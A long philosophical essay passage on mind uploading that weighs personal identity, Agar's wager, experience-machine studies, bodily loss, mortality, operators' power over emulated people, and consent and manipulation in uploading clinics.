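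Parfit's view that we should care about psychological connection rather than identity gives a better answer, because DigiDave has that connection to Dave whether or not BioDave is alive. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog compares several uploads of one person to identical twins. About one early embryo in 200 splits in two. The twins can't both be the original embryo, since one can die while the other lives, yet it would be odd to mourn the embryo.

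If we accept Parfit's view, the existence of a living original no longer shows that the upload is a mere replica. There would still be a dispute about who gets Dave's house, and a serious objection to any clinic that makes the copy first and destroys the body a week later. By then BioDave has lived a week apart from DigiDave and may be begging to live. Someone can accept that Dave survives as DigiDave and still say that the clinic should not kill BioDave.

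### How philosophers answered in 2020

A second survey of philosophers, in 2020, asked directly about uploading, in a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The table compares the answers with those to the teletransporter question, which the survey asked again. The table's figures include people who accept or lean towards an answer, and exclude those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

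| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% (279) | 54.2% (551) | 18.4% (187) |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% (555) | 40.1% (631) | 24.8% (390) |

About twice as many philosophers called uploading death as called it survival. We can't tell why from the question, but some may think the upload would be conscious but a different person, and others that it would feel nothing. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain some of the gap between the uploading and teletransporter rows, since the teletransporter produces an ordinary living brain. In the same survey, 67.1 per cent said that Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese.

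The numbers are rough, even though they are reported with decimals. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions. Bourget and Chalmers warn that both facts could bias the results.

A general dislike of technology probably does not explain the majority view. In the same survey, 64.2 per cent called human genetic engineering permissible, and slightly more people said they would choose immortality than said they would not. According to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the results, people who think they would survive teleportation also tend to think they would survive uploading. Chalmers reports that in 2009 philosophers with a psychological view of identity called teleportation survival rather than death by 67 per cent to 22, while those with a biological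 view called it death by 70 per cent to 12. Their answers may follow from their theories, or they may have chosen theories to fit what they already felt about teleportation. Either way, most of them have an answer that fits a general view of identity, while someone who feels only discomfort does not.

### Agar's wager

A person who thinks she would probably survive uploading might still refuse to risk it. Agar bases an argument on this thought, which he calls Searle's Wager after Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent even if God is unlikely to exist. He assumes that uploading destroys the brain, and sets out the possible results roughly as follows.

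| | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live on with an improved biological body | You live on with an improved biological body |
| You upload | You live on with far greater powers | You are dead |

Agar argues that it is irrational to upload unless you are certain that you would survive, and that nobody is entitled to be certain. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that computers can think. That is enough to defend the view in a seminar, but it leaves a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right that they can't. Agar says that this chance, or even a smaller one, makes uploading a bad bet.

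Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that a rule against actions that might kill you can't guide anyone, because too many actions might. His examples, as summarized by Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, include crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar is willing to accept. The implants carry some risk of death because Agar could be wrong that surgeons can replace one part of a brain without harming the rest. Pascal could ignore how small a probability was because he was promising an infinite reward. The possible gain and loss from uploading are both finite, so the size of the risk matters.

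Agar agreed in his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). He had already written in his 2011 paper that a tiny probability was not enough, although he also wrote there that the Wager required only the possibility that Searle was right. The remaining disagreement is about amounts, and some arithmetic shows where it lies.

Let B be the value of staying biological, U the value of surviving as an upload, and p the chance that uploading kills you. Death counts as zero. Uploading is then worth (1 − p) × U on average, and it beats staying biological only if

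(1 − p) × U > B, which means p < 1 − B/U.

Suppose that surviving as an upload would give you 1,000 good years, and that every year counts the same.

| Years left if you stay biological (B) | Uploading pays if the chance of death is below |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.96 |

With Agar's 20 per cent chance of death, uploading is worth 800 years on average. Someone with 900 biological years ahead of her should refuse, and someone with 40 should accept. If the chance of death is only 5 per cent, even the first person should accept. So Agar's "or less" holds only if staying biological is nearly as good as surviving as an upload.

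Agar expects medicine to extend biological life enormously before anyone can upload a mind, because uploading would require a complete understanding of the brain. He makes an exception for people who are already dying and have little to lose. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025) opens with such a patient, who has hours to live after a car crash and must choose between an upload and a dangerous brain transplant. If the transplant offers an even chance of 40 more years, B is 20 expected years, and uploading is the better choice unless it is more than 98 per cent likely to kill the patient.

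In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Danaher finds a gap in the prediction that life extension is likely to arrive before mind uploading. A patient's choice depends on which treatments exist when she has to decide, so the prediction doesn't help her if life extension isn't available by then.

Agar also argues that extra benefits matter less the more we already have. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average. Similarly, an upload may be a million times cleverer than an enhanced human, but people may not find its life much more desirable. Levy replies that this depends on how much people already have. A millionaire may find another million dull but the larger prize exciting, and people who have already lived for centuries may likewise find uploading exciting. Neither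 Agar nor Levy can know what such people will want, so U could be far above B or barely above it.

The chance of death is just as hard to settle. Agar's 2012 answer is that modesty requires you to take seriously the possibility that you are wrong when people with the same evidence, and no ulterior motive, disagree with you. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a bet in which you win a little money if your philosophical beliefs are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take the bet. Danaher objects that this only repeats the Wager in a more general form. The example also makes refusing the obvious choice because the prize is so small, whereas a dying patient who uploads could gain 1,000 years.

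Counting philosophers' votes is a poor way to measure a probability, but if we did use the survey as a guide, 551 votes for death against 279 for survival would put p at about 0.66. Uploading would then be worthwhile only for people with fewer than about 336 biological years left. There may also be no probability here to measure. A commenter on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a LessWrong post about Agar's paper, calls it a confused question to ask how likely it is that you will "really go on". Parfit's followers could say something similar, because once we know that the upload is conscious and has the right connection to Dave, they see no further fact that could turn out badly for him. But they can still be unsure whether the upload is conscious, and Agar relies on that doubt.

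If the uploaded person survives, p is zero. Uploading is then the better choice whenever U is greater than B, and the Wager gives no reason against it. Another of Agar's worries still applies. He thinks a parent whose mind was vastly enhanced might stop caring about her children, and that she would be appalled to learn beforehand that this will happen. If so, U could be lower than B, and she would have reason to refuse even if she were certain to survive.

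### Mistaking these objections for squeamishness

A novelist can declare that everyone who uploads survives, and a reader who still feels that something terrible has happened may then look irrational. This doesn't show that people who call real uploading death are irrational, because the novelist's declaration applies only to the story. Similarly, a novel in which homeopathy cures cancer would not make real oncologists prejudiced for warning their patients against homeopathy.

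Enthusiasts sometimes make this mistake outside fiction. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), Kenneth Hayworth imagines people a century from now saying that their grandparents died because they rejected brain preservation and uploading out of "ignorance and superstition". He argues that the pattern of connections in the brain is the seat of the self. If he is right, people who refuse to upload are mistaken about what they are, but that doesn't make them superstitious. More than half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey hold the same view.

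Some objectors are keen on radical technology. The New Atlantis reports that Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits), argues that uploading will not work. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* defends transhumanism but says that, for anyone who wants to go on existing, copying your mind and then killing your body is about as counterproductive as suicide. It favours repairing the body or adding artificial parts to it instead, so disgust at machines can't be behind its objection.

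### Asserting death after granting survival

The opposite mistake is to grant that the uploaded person survives and then argue as if she had died. Suppose a man agrees, for the sake of argument, that everyone in an uploaded city is conscious and is the same person as before. Later he calls the city a graveyard full of convincing recordings. He has taken back what he granted, probably without noticing.

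An objector who says he accepts that the uploaded person survives may still use words that assume she has gone, such as "replica", "recording" or "what is left of her". We can ask him to use her name instead. If he can say only that Maria's copy is happy in the computer, and not that Maria is, he hasn't really accepted that the upload is Maria.

It works better to ask Martin directly whether he would withdraw his verdict if he were as certain that Maria survived the upload as he is that he survived last night's sleep.

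If he says yes, his objection was that uploading kills. That gives him a good reason to oppose real uploading while he doubts that people survive it, but no reason to condemn uploading that they do survive. If he says no, something other than death bothers him. He should say what it is and take it through the same tests as Ruth. If he can't imagine being certain, he is judging a different case, in which the person might not survive.

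He may also withdraw only part of his objection, lowering his wrongness rating for the city's uploading from 9 out of 10 to 4. He still has to explain the 4 without appealing to the graveyard.

Ruth's friend Ben, who approves of uploading, should answer the reverse question. Would he withdraw his approval if he were certain that everyone in the city had died and been replaced by happy replicas? If he wouldn't, his approval never depended on anyone's survival, and he ought to tell people that before they follow his advice and upload.

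## Objections to the life an uploaded person would lead

Suppose Martin says he would still condemn uploading the city even if he were certain that Maria had survived it. His objection might be about how somebody persuaded her to upload, the people she left behind, or the life she now leads. In the last case, he might say that nothing around her is real, that she has lost her body, or that somebody else controls the machine she depends on. Each of these complaints could give a moral reason or only express discomfort.

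### Contact with reality

The best-known argument for caring about reality is a thought experiment from *The Experience Machine*, in which Nozick (1974) imagines a device that gives people any experience they want. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She has chosen her experiences in advance from a large library, but while in the tank she believes they are really happening. Every two years she comes out to choose more. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

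Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in, and he gives three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings have made. If these are good reasons, hedonism is false. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, so they would have to say that the customer loses nothing by plugging in.

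When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he used a case without a machine, asking whether we would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deceptions they never discovered. Critics praise their art but mock it in private, their partners are secretly having affairs, and their children secretly detest them. Few parents would wish for this. Anyone who objects to such a life holds that it is bad for a person to be deeply wrong about the things she cares about most, a principle that also applies outside computers. If Maria believes that her neighbours are people when they are puppets run by a program, Martin can object on the same ground.

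A critic may call an uploaded woman's life fake even if she knows exactly where she is and her neighbours are people who uploaded when she did. He should then say which of her beliefs is false, or what she lacks that she thinks she has. If he can't, he is only expressing how he feels about computers.

### What people choose when the story changes

Philosophers long treated people's refusal to plug into the experience machine as decisive evidence against hedonism. Felipe De Brigard doubted this, and in a 2010 paper he reversed the story, telling students that they had been living in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions. In one he said nothing about the students' real lives, in another he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and in the third he said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

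Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's story and then a new one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and he enjoyed the machine far more. He must now choose one permanently. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reused the Boris story but made him equally happy in both.

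In a 2018 study, Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* summarizes their results. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked one group of Americans to imagine a machine that serves one person and simulates improved versions of everybody that person likes. He told a second group that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

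| Study | Choice | Machine or pill | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 16% | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | An experience pill | 53% | 47% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for an undescribed life | 46% | 54% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for prison | 87% | 13% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
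| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% | 90% |
| Weijers | A solitary machine | 42% | 58% |
| Weijers | A solitary machine, when family and friends have entered theirs | 68% | 32% |

De Brigard attributes his students' answers to status quo bias, which the reversal test is also designed to detect. He reasoned that if people refused Nozick's machine because they value reality, many more of his students should have wanted to leave the machine they imagined already being in. He concluded that people want to keep the life they are used to, whether it is real or virtual.

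The evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 per cent figure in support, but students in that group would have gone to prison if they had left the simulation. The Monaco version is a better test because life outside is luxurious. But according to Weijers, De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one student.

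The Boris study gives a better idea of how large the status quo bias might be. Support for the machine was 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's story. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. The even division directly addresses the bias, and choosing for a stranger may also weaken it, so the bias accounts for perhaps 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

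Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who leave a machine lose the friends and places they know, and that wanting to keep them isn't irrational. Weijers's later survey fits this explanation, because participants found reality much less attractive once it no longer contained their families, even though the machine offered only simulations of them.

More people accepted Hindriks and Douven's pill than the machine. This could be because a pill is more familiar than a tank, or because it leaves the person who takes it among real people in the real world. The comparison therefore doesn't show which feature of the machine puts people off.

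In Rowland's study, 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality. A person who doubts that reality matters should still choose it if she loses nothing by doing so, in case it does matter. The study suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

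Many participants also didn't accept the story as written. Of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study, 34 per cent gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the risk that the machine might break down. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from such biases. Among people who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misread or resisted the story.

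A survey can't establish what makes a life good, but it can show whether a reason matters to people who don't share a particular distaste. Contact with reality does matter to them, though many will give up some of it for a happier life or for company. Martin therefore has to weigh what Maria lost against what she gained. If she spent her last biological years in pain, he may find that she gained more.

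### Virtual things and shared worlds

Chalmers defends life in a virtual world by arguing, in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and *Reality+* (2022), that virtual objects are real. A virtual tree is a structure of data in a computer. It can fall on a virtual car and crush it, because one set of data changes another. Maria would be under an illusion only if she thought the tree was made of wood. A virtual kitten may not be a kitten, but a conversation in a virtual café is still a conversation, and Maria ought to keep a promise she makes there.

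Nozick's first two reasons for refusing the experience machine do not apply to Maria as long as she makes her own choices. The machine's customer picks his experiences beforehand and then has nothing left to do. Maria can write a novel in a virtual world that responds to her, and she can be kind or cruel to neighbours who will suffer if she is cruel.

In 1989 Nozick imagined a shared version, with everyone floating in the same tank and each given a matching part of one illusion. He thought this might be less objectionable than a solitary machine, but still objectionable, because we want our surroundings to be actual as well as shared. But the people in his tank don't know they are in it, so Martin should test company and knowledge separately. Maria might live among simulated neighbours and know that she is alone. She would lack companionship, but nobody would have fooled her. Or a whole town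 might live together in a computer without knowing it. Its residents would have real marriages but be wrong about where they were and who could switch them off.

If Maria has both company and knowledge, only Nozick's third reason is left, that she is confined to a world people have made. But she need not be confined to it, since an uploaded astronomer could study data from a telescope in Chile, much as astronomers in London do now. If the operator cut off all news from outside, Martin would have grounds to complain, just as he would if a government did the same to a town.

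In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. These users meet other people and know they have logged in, so their experience supports the kind of virtual life Chalmers describes rather than life in Nozick's experience machine.

These objections don't depend on uploading itself, because a biological person can also spend her life in a tank, and an uploaded person with a robot body could walk around Madrid and visit her sister.

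### The loss of the body

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller criticised uploading in a 2012 article, *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, which describes it as the point at which machinery has replaced the whole human body. He mainly argues that we have little reason to think that a working copy of a brain would have similar experiences, and even less to think that it would be the same self. Granting identity sets both of these arguments aside. But an objector can still build on his concern with the body by turning it into a claim about what makes a life good:

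1. Some of the best things in life, such as dancing or carrying a sleeping child to bed, are things that people do with their bodies.
2. Having the experience of doing them is not enough.
3. A person without a body can't do them.
4. So uploading takes away something valuable, even if the uploaded person feels as happy as before.

The second premise is the same as Nozick's first reason, and many people who feel no disgust at uploading would accept it. Whether the third premise applies to Maria depends on what kind of body, if any, she has after the upload. If she exists only as a voice on a screen, she has lost a great deal. If she has a robot body that can feel warmth and weight, she can still carry her child to bed.

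If Martin says that a robot body doesn't count because it isn't flesh, he has to consider a woman with an artificial hand who strokes her son's hair. If he thinks she is really stroking it, the material alone can't disqualify a robot body. He could reply that she is a living organism with one artificial part, whereas Maria has no living part. That is a real difference, but he still has to explain why it makes what Maria does less valuable. Pregnancy needs a living body, so an uploaded woman may have lost the chance of it. But plenty of people never become pregnant, and few people think their lives are defective for that reason.

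A man paralyzed from the neck down can't dance or carry his daughter, so if Martin says that a life without these things isn't worth living, he is saying it about this man too. Many people with severe paralysis would disagree. Martin can make the more modest claim that paralysis takes away something good but leaves a life well worth living. The same would then be true of an upload without a body.

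The modest claim can still support an objection to some uploading. A surgeon should refuse to cut a healthy man's spinal cord at his request, though she might rightly risk paralysing a patient to remove a tumour that would otherwise kill him. Someone who reasons this way can object when a healthy person gives up her body for a life on a screen, and accept it when she is dying. A critic could answer that the healthy person gains a thousand years while the surgeon's healthy patient gains nothing, but they would then be arguing about harms and benefits rather than about whether uploads are repulsive.

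### Dignity and the length of a human life

Kass connects the dignity of human life with its limits. His 2001 essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* argues that people would be worse off without death from old age. He thinks that knowing we will die keeps us interested in life and makes us serious about using our time. He also links mortality to our love of beauty, and to virtues such as courage, because a person who can't die can't risk her life for anybody.

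The courage argument is the easiest to test. Suppose Maria keeps a backup that would restore her after any accident. When she runs into a burning building to save a child, she risks less than a biological firefighter, and we might admire her less. But she can still risk pain, disgrace or the loss of her friends, and people already show courage in facing these. The argument supports the claim that backups would make one kind of courage rarer, but it doesn't show that a life with backups lacks dignity.

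Kass also uses his argument against research that would greatly extend biological lives, so it isn't mere unease about computers. He needn't condemn prostheses or the care of paralysed people, because neither removes the limits he values. But he has to explain why curing a child of leukaemia, which may add seventy years to her life, is different from adding seventy years to an old man's life. He can say that the child is only getting a normal lifespan, but under the reversal test he would then have to explain why the normal lifespan is the right one.

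Kass objects to very long lives, and uploading is only one way to have one. If an engineer set Maria's program to stop after eighty years, she would face death as we do. Anyone who accepts Kass's argument should find that upload less troubling than a pill that kept her body young for a thousand years. Someone who still finds the upload worse has some other objection and should try to identify it.

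People also appeal to human nature more directly. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human experience as we know it. Its author can't see why anyone should care about a machine whose only satisfaction is making paperclips, and worries that competition would push post-human beings in that direction. This gives a reason for the objection, and the reason applies to animals and computers alike. The post also suggests measuring consciousness by likeness to one's own mind, which would mean that an American should regard somebody in Africa as slightly less conscious than another American. The author finds this consequence hard to accept.

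One commenter on the post imagines a species that has never known humour or love. Its members could use the post's method to conclude that our humour and love were worthless. The author is willing to accept this and denies that the species would be making an objective mistake. The commenter then asks about aliens who feel nothing like pain and see nothing wrong with torturing us. Anyone who thinks these aliens would be missing something has to give up the idea that only experiences like their own matter.

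This form of the objection hardly applies to a newly uploaded Maria, whose mind is as human as it was the day before. It becomes relevant if she changes so much that she no longer cares about anything a human being would recognise, but a drug or a brain injury might do the same to a biological person. If someone says only that an upload "isn't human", and can't name anything Maria has stopped caring about or become unable to do, they are describing what she is made of.

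### Power over the person in the machine

Anders Sandberg helped to write a technical plan for brain emulation in 2008, so he is hardly uncomfortable with the idea. But in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he warns that emulated people would be extremely vulnerable, because for them computer security is the same as personal safety. Anyone with access to the computer could erase them, alter their minds, read their private thoughts, or copy them without their knowledge.

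"Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm, shows what this could mean. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. The man scanned, Miguel Acevedo, survives the procedure but loses control of the file, and other people copy it and put the copies to work. He comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but that never happens. The article describes him as if he were popular software and lists the tasks that suit him. The copies wake up cheerful because he was scanned before anyone understood what people would do with uploads.

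The story has no blood in it and its narrator stays calm, so it is already the flat description we would ask Ruth to write. Most readers will still think that somebody has done the copies a terrible wrong, and they can explain that the copies never agreed to the work, aren't paid and can't leave. Readers could make the same complaints about a labour camp. We can't learn from fiction how likely any of this is, but we can test a principle on an unlikely case.

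The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a similar case in more detail in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. A company builds an imaginary emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe before it sells her labour, the company stages false escapes to see what she does when she thinks she is free. When it dislikes her choices, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It finds that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps putting her back into that state. It also makes copies of her to solve parts of a problem, and they exist just long enough to report their answers.

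Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. The company may wrong Emma by creating her for such a purpose. It also destroys her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad don't present the story as a forecast. Emma is not an upload of one particular person, so the objection to her creation doesn't apply to Maria, though it would apply to copies of Maria made to do a job. An operator could commit the other nine wrongs against Maria herself.

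The suffering could also be on a far larger scale than a human captor can inflict. At one stage of the story, the company runs Emma for about ten million years of her own time in just under two calendar years. At that rate, a technician who left a painful test running for eight hours overnight would inflict more than 4,500 years of pain in total across all the copies running.

The company might answer that Emma's life is good overall because it could give her enough pleasure to outweigh the bad. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A man who helped a colleague get a large pay rise has no right to punch her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch would do harm. They add that giving pleasure to one copy does nothing for a copy the company has already deleted. A strict consequentialist would resist the first reply, but he would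 resist the second only if he thinks one person's pleasure can make up for another's suffering.

### Why the objection needs no disgust

Martin can test this objection the same way as Tom's objection to secret override codes. He should also condemn an employer who secretly drugs a biological worker so that she forgets each day's work and comes back every morning eager to start. He should drop the objection if Maria owns her computer and nobody else can read or change her mind, however strange he finds her life. Someone who loves the idea of uploading has more reason to worry about power over uploaded people than someone who hates it, because she may be uploaded herself.

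The operator's power to pause Maria is objectionable because he might use it whenever he liked and answer to nobody. A vaguer objection, that it is creepy for anyone to be able to pause her at all, is weaker. An anaesthetist interrupts a patient's consciousness for hours, and we don't mind, because the patient has agreed and the anaesthetist has to answer for it if the patient doesn't wake up.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because he has only what his master chooses to allow. If that is right, Maria has a complaint even if the operator is kind and never uses his power over her. Someone who cares only about outcomes would say that she faces a risk but has no complaint. The risk may still be large, because her safety depends on the character of the operator and of whoever takes over from him.

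An uploaded person's dependence on a computer can be worse than other kinds of dependence, for reasons unrelated to the strangeness of computers. A hospital also has great power over a patient on a ventilator, and we don't object to ventilators, but that patient has relatives who visit and staff who could testify, and a court can punish a doctor who harms her. An operator who can edit an uploaded person's memory could erase her knowledge of what he did to her, when she was the only witness. He could also change her so that she sincerely praised him, so her contentment would be poor evidence that he had treated her well.

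### Safeguards

This objection is to unchecked power, so it could be answered by limiting that power. Uploaded people would need the legal standing of persons, so that deleting one without her agreement counted as killing and putting a copy to work without pay counted as slavery. They would need a right to move to another operator, because someone who can leave is harder to mistreat. Nobody should be able to copy or edit Maria unless she agrees, and a permanent record outside the operator's control should show every time anyone pauses her or opens her file. Inspectors would need to be able to talk to her in private.

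Technical measures can only partly protect Maria. Encryption could protect her file in storage, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a program to run it, and whoever controls the building can still cut the power. Running her on several machines with different owners would at least prevent any single owner from stopping her.

Some writers doubt that ordinary law would be enough. *3. Uploading* argues that if uploads can copy or improve themselves, society will have to forbid some of these abilities or set conditions on them, and that only a legal system run by a trustworthy and superhuman AI could enforce the rules. The comments below the post give little reason to trust humans to do this instead. One commenter calls experimenting on an uploaded human and editing him dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Another says that troublesome uploads could simply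 be switched off, or copied less often than the others.

All these safeguards work only if someone other than the operator can enforce them. If the operator also appoints the inspectors and runs the courts, Maria has promises instead of rights, and Martin's objection stands even if the operator has behaved well so far.

### What would remove each objection

| Objection | Feature that it names | Does it depend on uploading as such? | What would remove it |
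|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | The person is deceived about what matters to her, has no real company, or makes no real choices | No. People can suffer all of these in biological life, and an uploaded person can avoid them | Telling her where she is, and giving her real company, choices that have effects, and contact with the outside world |
| The body and human nature | She can no longer do what people do with their bodies, no longer faces death, or no longer cares about anything human | Only partly. Paralysis, ageing research and brain injury raise the same issues, though an upload has no living body at all | A body that can act and feel, a limited lifespan for those who accept Kass's argument, and protection against drastic changes of character |
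| Power over the uploaded | Somebody can copy, pause, edit or delete her without answering for it | Only partly. Slaves and prisoners also live under other people's power, but uploading can make that power far more complete | Enforceable rights, control over her own file, the freedom to move, and inspectors and courts that the operator doesn't control |

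## Consent, manipulation and the people left outside

Martin may have no complaint about the life Maria leads now, since she knows where she is, lives among friends, and anyone who edits her has to answer for it. He could still object that the clinic wore her down until she said yes. Her happiness doesn't show that the clinic acted rightly, just as a patient's living thirty more years doesn't show that a surgeon was right to sedate her after she refused treatment. Whether Martin has a good reason to object depends on what makes consent valid and which kinds of influence invalidate it.

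### What consent to an upload would require

Medical ethicists treat consent as valid when a competent patient has received the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a particular description. If Maria agreed to join her uploaded husband and the clinic gave her a puppet that talks like him, she didn't consent to what happened.

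A patient can lose competence and regain it. A woman with a high fever, for example, may be unable to weigh the decision until the fever passes. If she won't recover the ability, doctors follow her advance directive or ask a proxy, though a directive she wrote before uploading existed won't mention it. Because nobody can undo a destructive scan, a clinic should ask a competent patient more than once and stop if she changes her mind, however often she has agreed before.

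Courts have used three standards for what doctors must disclose. One requires whatever professionals in the field usually mention, which wouldn't help the first uploading clinic because the field would have no customs yet. Another requires whatever a reasonable patient would want to know. That surely includes who controls the computer, whether she can move to a different one, and whether anyone may alter her values. The most demanding standard requires whatever matters to this particular patient, so a devout Catholic might need to hear whether a priest would give her communion after uploading. Consent isn't usually invalid just because a science is too new to answer every question. The first patient could therefore agree without knowing what a century in a computer is like, but the clinic couldn't withhold something it knew.

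Uploading may be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that changes what a person knows or values so radically that she can't grasp it beforehand. If so, and if consent requires her to grasp it, nobody could consent to uploading. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person giving it doesn't understand everything she ought to be told. Other philosophers think it is enough that she knows how little she understands and chooses anyway. A patient who says "I can't imagine it, but I'd rather find out than die" has understood her situation, unlike one who expects to be back in her garden by spring.

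Agreement is voluntary if nobody has coerced or manipulated the patient into it. Research participants have the further protection of being able to withdraw at any point. A patient can't withdraw from a destructive scan once it has begun, so a long wait between her agreement and the scan has to provide some of that protection by giving her time to change her mind.

A refusal doesn't have to meet these conditions. If a patient has misunderstood her options, her consent may be invalid, but the doctor must usually still respect her refusal.

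### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains the dispute with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something she has decided against. His reasons haven't persuaded her. He might now nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the dangers of her plan, or make her doubt her own judgement.

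On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such advertisements worked. None of Irving's tactics is that drastic, but a milder account requires only that the influence be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation this way, as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they argue that online manipulation can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. If they are right, manipulation can wrong someone who ends up better off.

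The obvious counterexample to the hidden-influence account of manipulation is a teenager who openly nags his parents for a phone. A defender of the account can answer that the nagging is annoying but isn't manipulation, because the parents are free to weigh it like anything else and the decision is still theirs.

A second account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone else's fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and makes him jealous without grounds. This account also has trouble with nagging, because the parents may have no false beliefs.

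The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who describe such cases claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets her to act against her better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition could cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes we can often do without a definition if we identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. Ruth did much the same when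 she wrote her objection to the lying clinic as an argument.

### Selected facts, desperate patients and ruined alternatives

Suppose the clinic tells Maria only true things. She hears that 98 per cent of uploaded people are glad they did it, and she talks to a cheerful former neighbour. The clinic doesn't mention that it can edit uploaded people's feelings, which might be why they are glad. On the trickery account, the clinic has manipulated her because it has led her to trust a survey she has no good reason to trust. On the hidden-influence account, it has manipulated her if she couldn't easily find out what was missing. Her consent is invalid even though the clinic put no pressure on her, because the clinic withheld something any reasonable patient would want to know.

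The clinic can't mention everything, as it might say in its defence. A surgeon, too, has to choose whether to give the survival rate or the death rate first, even though the framing can sway the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence by comparing it to a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but a man still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. We can ask whether the clinic would have chosen the same facts if it had wanted Maria to decide well rather than to say yes. It could pass this test if it left out the history of computing, but not if it left out the editing.

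Next, suppose the clinic makes an honest offer to a man with a week to live. His situation is desperate, but the clinic didn't cause it, and the offer gives him an extra option. Surgeons often make offers like this to dying patients, and few people think a patient's fear of death invalidates his consent. If it did, no patient who feared death could validly consent to an operation that might save his life.

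The same reasoning applies to a lonely widow who uploads for company, but her loneliness makes her easier to manipulate. The clinic might message her at three in the morning because it knows she is awake then. It might tell her that nobody outside will ever want her, or invent a deadline. It might also give her an artificial friend that, after a year of daily conversation, says it will stop talking to her unless she uploads. These tactics would be just as wrong if the clinic were selling her something else.

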